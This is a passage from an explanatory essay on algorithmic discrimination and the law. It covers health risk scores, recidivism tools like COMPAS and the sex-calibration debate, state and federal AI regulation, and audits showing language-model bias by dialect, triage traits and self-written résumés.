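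It is unclear how the inquiry ended or whether any patient brought a discrimination claim over the score. Few could have done so, since patients ranked too low would rarely have known that the software had ranked them. In 2024 New York told insurers to test AI tools for bias and to look for a less biased alternative if one group fared worse, but the memo described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* covers underwriting and pricing, not who gets extra care.

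The main federal provision, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health-insurance law), forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban by rule to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tool, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decision-making. HHS includes risk-assessment and eligibility tools, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so a score that prompts a doctor to consider enrolling someone probably qualifies, though an insurer's budget forecast probably does not.

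Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use whose inputs "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability" (reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2024), and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

This duty depends on a tool's inputs, but the cost score's flaw was in its label. The score did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have had to list it, and the duty to reduce the risk of discrimination does not seem limited to the trait that put a tool on the list. If the maker had dropped age and sex, a hospital would no longer have had to list the score, but the racial gap would have remained. The general ban would still have applied, but no one would have been required to look for the gap.

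The rule was still in force in 2026, but how far it applies to race has become doubtful. In June, HHS gave notice that a court had struck down the gender-identity parts of the 2024 regulations, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026), and said that the core protections stayed in effect. The Code of Federal Regulations still listed the provision on decision tools in mid-July. Later that month, HHS followed other federal agencies in ending disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, the statute on race discrimination in federally funded programmes.

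That change applies only to Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and several courts have read it as adopting Title VI's standard of proof too. On that reading, an unintended racial gap in a hospital's score no longer violates federal health-care law. HHS still enforces both laws and will consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. In September 2026 it announced that Duke's medical school had violated both laws in its admissions.

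Disabled patients may have more protection. In *CVS v. Doe*, people with HIV argued that an insurance plan's requirement to use mail-order pharmacies had a disparate impact on them and so violated Section 1557 and an older disability statute (CHLPI, 2025). The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the parties withdrew it in 2021 before the court ruled.

### How a court would judge the choice of cost

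A claim of intentional discrimination would probably fail. The software did not use race, and nobody has suggested that its maker chose cost to exclude Black patients. A hospital that kept using the score after reading the study would be in a weaker position, but knowing about a harmful effect is not enough to show intent. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that intentional discrimination requires acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

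The New York officials believed their law covered unintended effects. Under such a law, a claimant would first have to deal with the selection rates, which favour Black patients, by persuading the court to compare equally sick patients. Courts already do something similar in employment cases when they compare an employer's workforce with the qualified people available rather than the whole population. Comparing equally sick patients requires health records, so an audit that contained only scores, races and costs would help the hospital.

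The hospital would then defend cost as a legitimate target, and it would have a fair case, because the programme exists partly to save money and cost is the industry's usual yardstick. Its experts could also show that the predictions were calibrated for both races. But the defence is weakened by the software's stated purpose, which was to predict complex health needs. Care-management programmes also prevent emergencies while increasing spending on primary care and help at home, so even a hospital interested only in money should care more about avoidable costs than total costs.

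The avoidable-cost model is the claimant's best evidence. The 3% of patients it scored highest accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, and 21.0% of them were Black. The figures for the total-cost model were 18.7% and 14.1%. In a disparate-impact case, the avoidable-cost model is an alternative that serves the hospital's aim better and harms the protected group less. Few claimants could produce similar evidence, because Obermeyer and colleagues needed the software's inputs, its training target and years of health records to produce theirs.

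A court might well decide differently if an insurer used the same score to set aside money for next year's bills. The insurer would then need to predict total cost, which the total-cost model does best, and the gap in illness would not make the forecast wrong.

Changing the label is also legally safer than adjusting the scores. A hospital that lowered the cutoff for Black patients would treat people differently by race, which Title VI forbids. The July 2026 rule also removed a provision that had let funding recipients give race special consideration to reach groups they served poorly. A model trained on avoidable costs or chronic conditions applies one standard to everyone and needs no information about race.

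In Britain, a hospital could not justify the score by saying only that it saved money. The Court of Appeal held in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) that avoiding cost is not a legitimate aim by itself, though an organisation's need to live within its means can be. The hospital would still have to show that ranking patients by total cost was a proportionate way to stay within its budget. That would be hard once it knew that a score trained on a different label identified more of the avoidable costs.

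## Recidivism scores for men and women

The maker of the health-risk score could shrink its racial gap by predicting something better than cost, without using race as an input. The gap between men and women in scores that predict reoffending is harder to close. Women reoffend less often than men with the same score, and the simplest correction is to include sex as an input to the model. Courts have rejected this kind of correction in workplace pensions and private insurance, even when the statistics behind it were sound, but a Wisconsin court allowed it in criminal sentencing.

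### The dispute over COMPAS

Arguments about bias in recidivism scores usually start with race and COMPAS. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help American officials place and supervise offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview, but not race, to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. The table takes ProPublica's error rates from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and the base rates from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). Its last row can be calculated from the other three.

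| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled high-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low-risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled high-risk | about 63% | about 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased against Black defendants because of the second and third rows. Northpointe replied by citing the fourth row, arguing that the high-risk label meant much the same for both races. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race. She also found that its error rates differed between the races wherever she set the high-risk cutoff, including at the higher cutoff that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

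The two sides agreed on these figures but chose different standards of fairness. Simple arithmetic shows why COMPAS could not meet both.

### Why the error rates had to differ

In a group of *N* people, a share *p* will reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

1. The group contains *pN* reoffenders, and the score flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them.
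2. For each reoffender it flags, the score also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who will not reoffend. That makes *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags.
3. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, the score flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and 200 of the other 500 people, so FPR is 0.40. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the other 700 people, so FPR is 0.17.

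A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 and keep PPV at 0.6, but the score would then miss 74% of that group's reoffenders. With the Broward County base rates, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both groups would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates can therefore explain about 16 points of the 21-point gap between them.

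The formula takes the base rates as given, but label bias can distort them because these records count arrests rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor offences, such as drug use. A score calibrated for arrests can therefore overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend. Arrests for violent crime are probably less distorted.

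### What a sex-blind score gets wrong

COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race without using race, but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted the Broward County records and found that men with a score of 7 reoffended more than 60% of the time, while women with the same score reoffended less than half the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and the gap was about two points across the whole scale. *Beyond Incompatibility*, a 2022 paper on trade-offs between fairness criteria, reached the same conclusion by examining the errors, which were mostly high scores for women and low scores for men.

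Other tools show the same pattern. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) studied 14,310 federal offenders whom probation officers had scored with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which does not use sex as an input. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises their results. Among people rated "moderate", the chance of a new arrest was 37% for women and 52% for men. At any given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested again, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people equally well in both sexes. If sex replaced Indigenous status in the regression that Ewert's expert proposed, *c* would be well away from zero and *d* close to it. *Comparing meters to yards*, which used records of 241,596 youths in ten states, also reports that supposedly gender-neutral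 tools often put girls in too high a risk category.

The error is larger for women because most offenders are men. If 85 of every 100 people in the moderate band were men, the band as a whole would have an arrest rate of about 50%. An official who applied that figure to everyone would overstate the women's risk by 13 percentage points and understate the men's by two.

The audits that lawyers and regulators know best would miss this. Women's PCRA scores are slightly lower than men's on average, entirely because men have longer criminal records, so an audit of selection rates would show that the tool flags men more often and would not suggest a problem for women. A name-swap test would also find nothing, because the tool does not use sex as an input. An auditor would have to compare outcomes for men and women with the same score.

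Developers can correct the error by adding sex as an input or by fitting separate models for men and women. They can also leave the score alone and tell officials what it means for each sex, as Skeem and her co-authors suggest. All of these corrections treat a man and a woman with identical records differently. Collecting better information might not avoid this, because according to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women in many places reoffend less often than men even after researchers account for criminal history, age and drug use. Adding an input that helps only because it reveals someone's sex would be an indirect way of adding sex.

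The correction would also create a gap in error rates. If half of the men and 30% of the women reoffend, and the corrected score has the PPV and FNR from the earlier example, it would flag 40% of the men who do not reoffend and 17% of the women who do not. By the standard that ProPublica applied to race, the corrected score would be biased against men.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when he ruled out probation. He imposed sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

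Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing in part that COMPAS violated his right to due process by taking his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that a tool that ignored sex would apparently misclassify both men and women. She reasoned that if using sex made the score more accurate, it served defendants as well as institutions and had no discriminatory purpose. She also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex.

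The ruling is a weaker precedent for using gender to improve accuracy than it first appears, because Loomis had not brought an equal-protection claim and the Wisconsin court did not decide whether one would succeed. He had cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), an equal-protection case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had offered statistics showing that young men were more likely to drink and drive, and the Court found such generalisations too loose to justify the law.

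The court also accepted the accuracy argument on little evidence. Nobody had validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and the court required in the same opinion that judges be warned of this. The other required warnings concern the secrecy of the scoring method, studies suggesting that the tool overestimates minority offenders' risk, and the need to keep updating it. A judge may consider the score but may not let it determine the sentence.

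The court also did not know how COMPAS used sex, because Northpointe kept the method secret. Loomis believed that being male raised his score. The state said that everyone answered the same questions and that COMPAS then compared each person with a reference group of the same sex. If the state was right, the comparison could have further overstated women's risk relative to men's. If women's raw scores were lower than men's by the small margin that Skeem and her co-authors found for the PCRA, the median man would rank above 50% of men, but a woman with the same raw score would rank above about 63% of women. She would get a higher rating on the 1-to-10 scale, although she is less likely to reoffend than he is. Ranking people within their own sex gives accurate risks only if the report also tells the judge how often men and women at each rank reoffend.

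### Pensions and insurance premiums

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power lost its case even though its statistics were better than any offered in *Loomis*. Women live longer than men on average, so a monthly pension for life costs more to provide for the average woman. The department, which employed 2,000 women and 10,000 men, therefore required women to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men.

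In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that requiring women to make larger pension contributions than men violated Title VII. The statute protects "any individual", and many of the women would die younger than the average man despite having taken home less pay throughout their working lives. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that women live longer on average, but wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disadvantage someone it does not fit. The department argued that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Stevens replied that better risks always subsidise worse ones in insurance, as when healthy workers subsidise sick ones, and that Title VII has no defence based on cost.

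Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on this point. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for a job, but nobody can test how long she will live. Where individual assessment is impossible, he thought, an employer should be free to use reliable group figures. Recidivism scores raise the same difficulty, since nobody can know in advance whether a defendant will reoffend.

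In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) extended the ruling to retirement benefits, holding that an employer may not offer a plan that takes equal contributions from men and women but pays women less each month.

The European Union reached a similar result for private insurance. A 2004 directive on equal treatment barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums but let member states keep the practice where relevant and accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, according to *CJEU*, a case summary by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Belgium used this exception for life insurance, and a consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged it with two individuals. The European Court of Justice (2011) struck the exception down. Its reasoning was narrower than that of *Manhart*. The directive treated men and women as comparable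 for insurance purposes, so an exception with no end date worked against the directive's aim. The exception lapsed on December 21, 2012, as Pinsent Masons' *Test Achats* explains. Insurers may still use factors correlated with sex, such as a car's engine size, if these affect the risk in their own right.

*Manhart* and *Loomis* can both be good law because Title VII governs employers but not sentencing. The legality of correcting a risk score by sex therefore depends on who makes the correction. Suppose an employer buys a sex-blind recidivism score to screen applicants with criminal records. The score overstates the women's risk, and *Manhart* is an obstacle to correcting it by sex. The women would also have trouble bringing a disparate-impact claim, because the employer would still reject a smaller share of women than of men.

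### Accuracy as a defence

Corbett-Davies and Goel make the most thorough case for accuracy. They argue that a judge deciding whom to detain before trial should estimate each person's risk as well as possible, using sex if it helps, and apply one cutoff to everybody. The cutoff comes from weighing costs and benefits:

detain if risk ≥ (cost of detention) / (benefit of preventing a crime)

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, a judge should detain people with a risk of at least 50%. Suppose the judge uses the sex-blind COMPAS score and detains everyone with a 7 or more. The judge will then detain women with a 7, who are about as risky as men with a 5, but release men with a 6. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this discrimination against women, even if the judge doesn't intend it.

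They do not consider calibration sufficient, because a biased lender could satisfy it. A bank that judged applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history, might have a calibrated score and still refuse creditworthy people in poor areas.

They object to equal error rates because the rates depend on how many people in each group are near the cutoff. Suppose everyone's true risk of reoffending is either 60% or 20%, and a judge who knows each person's risk detains those at 60%. If half of group A and a fifth of group B are at 60%, he will wrongly detain 33% of the people in A who would not have reoffended and 11% of those in B. He has estimated every risk correctly and treated equally risky people alike. To equalise the rates, he would have to release some people in A at 60% or detain some in B at 20%. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against using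 equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

Deborah Hellman gives error rates more weight. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she says that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a person, whereas fairness concerns what the judge should do. The balance between wrongly detaining people and wrongly releasing them reflects how much weight a system gives each kind of mistake. By the Broward County figures, COMPAS wrongly labelled about 154 Black defendants high-risk for every 100 it wrongly labelled low-risk, compared with about 77 for every 100 among white defendants. Hellman treats a difference like this as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof. This caution is right, because in the example with two levels of risk, the judge applies the same rule to both groups but makes two wrong detentions for each wrong release in group A and one for every two in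 group B.

Hellman does not oppose using protected traits to make a model more accurate, and thinks American law permits it more often than people assume. Her other objection to accuracy as a defence is that an accurate prediction can compound an earlier injustice. A life insurer that charges battered women more may be right about their risk, but the higher premium adds to the harm they have already suffered. This helps explain why many people would accept sex in a recidivism score but reject race. If past mistreatment raised Black defendants' arrest rates, a score that used race would add to the harm, whereas few people think men's higher arrest rate results from injustice to men.

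The *Manhart* opinion warns that a general defence of accuracy might also justify using race, since actuaries could find racial differences in life expectancy too. This problem does not arise in practice for the PCRA. A study of more than 34,000 offenders found that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white people, so adding race would have improved its accuracy little. But if race did make a score more accurate, the argument for accuracy would support using it, and anyone who objects needs a reason other than accuracy.

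Accuracy also matters more for some decisions than for others. If the Los Angeles department had charged everyone the same rate, and men and women earned the same, the men would have paid about 2.5% more. Ignoring sex in pensions takes a small sum from each of many people, whereas ignoring it in bail decisions keeps particular women in jail who are less dangerous than men the judge releases. Criminal sentences also punish people for what they have done, and predicted risk is irrelevant to that. Skeem and her co-authors cite the view of Frase and colleagues that women may fairly get lighter sentences for their lower risk, provided that men's sentences remain proportionate to their offences and records.

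### The charge that Colorado's law would force false results

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order against state regulation of AI. It singles out a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, education and banking. According to the order, the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order directs the Commerce Department to list state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides them.

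The order leaves out the word "unlawful." Colorado's definition covered "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, as *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself after Congress decided not to* points out, so a company could defend a disparity that existing law allows, including one that reflects real differences and serves a legitimate need.

The charge would be stronger against a law that required equal false positive rates. Where base rates differ, a developer might meet that requirement by moving some people's scores away from the best estimate of their risk. Colorado's definition did not require this. A company worried about disparate impact could also choose a better label, as with the health score, or change how it uses the predictions without changing the predictions themselves. The federal ban on treating people differently by sex is a clearer case of law making a model less accurate.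 The administration's separate objection, that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional, does not depend on whether any predictions are false.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the state would challenge Trump's executive order on AI in court, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). Westword reported that lawmakers of both parties planned to keep regulating AI. They had already delayed the start of the state's 2024 AI law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Mondaq's *What Does Trump's AI Executive Order Mean for Colorado's AI Act*, and the law never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued over it in April 2026. On May 14, Colorado repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189, which requires compliance from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines,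 Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focused less on the technology than on its real-world results.

A July proposal in the federal campaign still named the repealed law, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Weiser has since drafted rules for the new law and scheduled a hearing on them for October 26, although enforcement was suspended in July because of xAI's suit, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Technology companies, banks and other businesses asked him to revise the draft, saying it might conflict with existing laws and left them too little time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports.

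## Dialect, homelessness and other traits that discrimination law rarely lists

The arguments over recidivism scores concern race and sex, which discrimination law covers. Language models also treat people differently because of how they write, whether they are homeless or which software edited their résumé. No federal discrimination statute in the United States lists any of these traits, so an auditor who uses the statutes to decide which groups to compare will not test for these differences.

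### The same words in two dialects

Psychologists who study attitudes to language have long used the matched-guise test. Listeners hear the same speaker in two languages or dialects, believe they are hearing two people, and rate each one's character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test to language models. It uses 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaces "I be" with "I am".

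The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured how probable the model thought various next words were. For an adjective *x*, the score is

association(x) = average of log[P(x | AAE text) / P(x | standard text)]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English (AAE). The prompts never mention race. Across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives associated with AAE included "lazy", "ignorant" and "dirty". The jobs most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard, and the least associated included professor, economist and psychologist.

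In two further experiments, the models judged imaginary defendants from a single tweet. They convicted 68.7% of those who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of AAE writers and 22.8% of standard English writers. Real courts do not decide cases this way, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. If an auditor counted acquittal as selection, the impact ratio would be 31.3 / 37.9 = 0.83, which shows how easily a dialect gap can pass the usual four-fifths rule.

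When Hofmann and colleagues asked language models about African Americans explicitly, the answers were much more favorable than those about speakers of African American English (AAE). Developers train models on human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans averaged 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For speakers of AAE, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice against African Americans than smaller ones, but more covert prejudice against speakers of AAE.

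The paper's most quoted claim, that these covert stereotypes are worse than any that researchers have recorded in humans, rests on an uneven comparison. The human surveys, which go back to 1933, asked people to choose adjectives for a named group, which measures overt attitudes. The same people might have judged a dialect more harshly. The claim that the models react to AAE in particular is better supported, because Appalachian English and text full of errors did not produce the same stereotypes.

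### What newer models do

None of those models is recent, but newer ones show the same result. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All of them were less likely to call a writer hireable when a self-introduction was in African American English (AAE), by 31 percentage points on average. All 19 also rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by about 3 points. An auditor who swapped only names would have reported a small advantage for Black applicants.

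Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. But the dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, and repeating each question 50 times does not make up for so few texts. The largest gap, 77 points, was for "professional tone", which many people would call a fair description of formal and informal writing rather than prejudice. The hireability results are better evidence of prejudice, because the introductions in each pair claim the same experience.

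Smaller tests have had similar results. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave three models 15 pairs of sentences, each with one in African American English (AAE) and one in standard English. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 10 of the AAE sentences and 3 of the standard ones. When it had to choose between janitor and software engineer as the writer's job, it picked janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE sentences and about half of the standard ones. The other two models showed little or no gap on the job question.

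Side-by-side comparison led models to rank identical applicants equally in the tests with names, but it can widen gaps between dialects. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between AAE tweets and their translations widened when the two appeared together. Telling the models which dialect was which widened the gaps further. Hofmann and colleagues got kinder answers when they named the group, but they named a race rather than a dialect, and developers may have trained models to be careful only about race.

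The evidence is thinner for housing. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested how ten models judged tenants, neighbours and roommates who wrote in AAE, standard American English, Nigerian Pidgin or Nigerian Standard English. Negative adjectives were more probable after AAE and Pidgin, typically by 10% to 20%. But these effects were only modestly larger than those from a control that compared people who liked red with people who liked blue. Some also made no sense as stereotypes, since Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet". The study also measured word probabilities, not decisions about tenants. When judging tenants, the models were more favourable to Nigerian Standard English than to standard American English, so two Nigerians could get opposite treatment depending on whether they wrote in Nigerian Standard English or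 Pidgin.

Language models can be biased against a dialect even when race is not a factor. Mainz University's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* reports that the bias was stronger in larger models and persisted when the researchers compared dialect with misspelled standard German. According to the broadcaster DW, the models described dialect speakers as uneducated farm workers who needed anger management.

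### Whether a dialect can count as a race

Federal courts have mostly sided with employers in disputes over accents and English-only rules, as in the *Fragante* and *Garcia* cases. The main ruling on African American English (AAE) concerns schools. In 1979 a federal judge held that the school board in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had failed Black children by ignoring the dialect they spoke at home, and ordered it to help teachers take that dialect into account when teaching reading. The statute in that case requires schools to overcome "language barriers", a requirement that Title VII, which covers employment, does not contain.

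A case about hair probably indicates how a court would treat an employer that discriminates by dialect. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), a company withdrew a job offer because Chastity Jones, who is Black, would not cut off her dreadlocks. The appeals court ruled for the company. It held that Title VII protects traits that people cannot change but not cultural practices, even those closely associated with a race. A court that followed this reasoning would probably treat dialect like a hairstyle, since many speakers of African American English can also write standard English.

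Claimants can instead argue that the dialect is a proxy, a neutral trait that stands in for a protected one. Courts accept this argument in two situations. In the first, someone uses the neutral trait because of its link to the protected one. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years' service needed for his pension. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because workers of different ages can have the same length of service. It would be age discrimination if the company assumed that long-serving workers were old and fired them for that reason.

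A neutral trait can match a protected one by definition. A British council let pensioners swim free at a time when the pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The House of Lords held in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) that this was direct sex discrimination, though the council had meant only to help people on low incomes.

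Dialect fits neither situation neatly. Some Black Americans do not use AAE and some people of other races do, so the match between dialect and race is far from exact. Models attach old racial stereotypes to AAE but not to Appalachian English, which suggests that they respond to AAE as a sign of race. The same response from a hiring manager would be good evidence of disparate treatment, but an employer who has never heard of the problem in these models has no racial motive.

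Statisticians have a more mechanical test, which asks whether the trait still predicts anything among people of the same race. Suppose an employer's records look like this:

| | Dialect speakers | Rated good at the job | Other applicants | Rated good at the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 600 | 50% | 400 | 50% |
| White | 100 | 60% | 900 | 60% |
| All | 700 | 51% | 1,300 | 57% |

A model given dialect but not race would predict that dialect speakers do about 5 points worse. Within each race dialect makes no difference, so the model is using it only as a proxy for race. If dialect speakers did worse than others of their own race, say because the job involves writing formal letters, dialect would have predictive power of its own. Most real traits have some predictive power of their own and some that comes from race, and no court has said how much may come from race.

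A claim of disparate impact, or of indirect discrimination in Britain, does not require proof of motive. The employer would probably argue that the job requires standard English, a defence that is strong for a copy editor and weak for a warehouse worker.

People who speak a regional dialect have fewer legal grounds for a claim. In 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart rejected the claim of a woman whose job application came back marked "Ossi", slang for an East German, with a minus sign beside it. The court held that East Germans are not an ethnic group. Germany's constitution does mention "homeland and origin", but that provision binds the state, not private employers.

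### Psychiatric history, homelessness and drug use in emergency triage

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency, often on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 for patients who need resuscitation to 5 for the least urgent. Auditors test language models on this task much as they test them with names. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), the researchers added one fact to a case, such as the patient's housing status, and calculated

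ΔESI = rating with the fact − rating without it

A positive value means the patient would wait longer. Since increases and decreases can cancel out, the researchers also report the average size of the change regardless of direction.

Some changes are medically justified. A history of injecting drugs makes fever and back pain more alarming, because together they can indicate an infection near the spine. An auditor who treated every change as bias would penalise a model for a medically sound response. In a 2026 audit in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues instead judged changes against what happened to the patients. A change is harmful if, for example, a patient who later deteriorated drops down the queue when the notes mention homelessness. According to Young and Matthews's summary of the results, five traits led to harmful changes and three did not. The table lists these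 traits alongside American law for hospitals that receive federal money.

| Trait | Harmful change | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric history | Yes | Usually covered by disability law, including past conditions and ones that staff wrongly assume |
| Substance use | Yes | Disability law covers alcoholism and recovery from addiction but generally not current illegal drug use |
| Age | Yes | Covered |
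| Homelessness | Yes | Not covered by federal discrimination law |
| Frequent visits | Yes | Not covered, though they may be a proxy for chronic illness |
| Race | No | Covered |
| Language | No | Partly covered, through national origin |
| Insurance | No | Not covered by discrimination law |

An audit limited to race and language would have found no problem with the models, but one that covered every protected characteristic, including disability, should have found at least the disparities by psychiatric history and age. So auditors are partly to blame when they shorten the legal list to the traits that are easiest to record, as New York's rule for hiring tools does.

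The Americans with Disabilities Act excludes current illegal drug use from its protection, but it still forbids denying someone health services because of that use if they are otherwise entitled to them. British regulations are stricter and do not count addiction to alcohol, nicotine or other drugs as an impairment unless it began with prescribed medicine. A 2012 Rhode Island law gives homeless people a right to emergency care without discrimination over their housing status.

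The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 does not depend on a list of protected traits. It requires hospitals to give anyone who comes to the emergency department an appropriate screening examination, which several appeals courts have read to mean the same screening that other patients with similar symptoms get. Under that reading, a homeless woman would not have to show why the hospital treated her differently. She would still have trouble challenging a model's triage rating alone, because triage sets the order in which patients see a doctor and is not itself the screening.

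In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews changed only the patient's sex, and all five models changed their triage ratings more often than the 5% allowed for noise. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the changes put women in the less urgent category about twice as often as men, but another model leaned slightly the other way. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of race or sex across 60 written cases. ChatGPT Health's recommendations did shift, mostly towards less urgent care, in borderline cases where the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. Legislatures are unlikely to ban discrimination against such patients, but hospitals would want to know about the effect.

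### Models that prefer their own résumés

Many applicants now use a language model to write a résumé that another language model will read. In 2025 Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang had models rewrite résumés that people had written, then asked the models to choose between the two versions. The models chose their own versions in a large majority of comparisons, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

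If the two kinds of applicant were legal categories, the impact ratio for those who wrote their own résumés would be between 0.63 and 0.81. Because they are not, the employer's published ratios for race and sex could show no disparity. A name-swap test would also miss the difference, since both copies of each résumé would come from the same writer. The disadvantage might fall more heavily on older applicants or on those who cannot pay for the better-known models, but only the effect on older applicants could lead to a claim. An applicant whom many employers reject because of how their résumé was written has no more legal recourse than the pymetrics applicants who got no recommendations.

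The researchers also found that simple measures aimed at a model's ability to recognise its own writing cut the preference by more than half. An employer could take these measures as soon as it knew of the problem.

### Searching for groups without a list

Auditors suspected the traits above before testing them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* describes one way to find more traits to test. The researchers collected candidates, such as time of arrival, from published work, then asked ChatGPT to suggest more, for a total of 32.

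Subgroup discovery searches the data for groups with high error rates, so auditors aren't limited to testing groups they already suspect are affected. In a simple version, an auditor fits a decision tree to half of the records to predict where the audited system makes mistakes. A decision tree is a model that splits people by one trait after another. It might show that mistakes are concentrated among homeless patients who arrive at night. The auditor then checks that group in the other half of the records, which were not used to find it.

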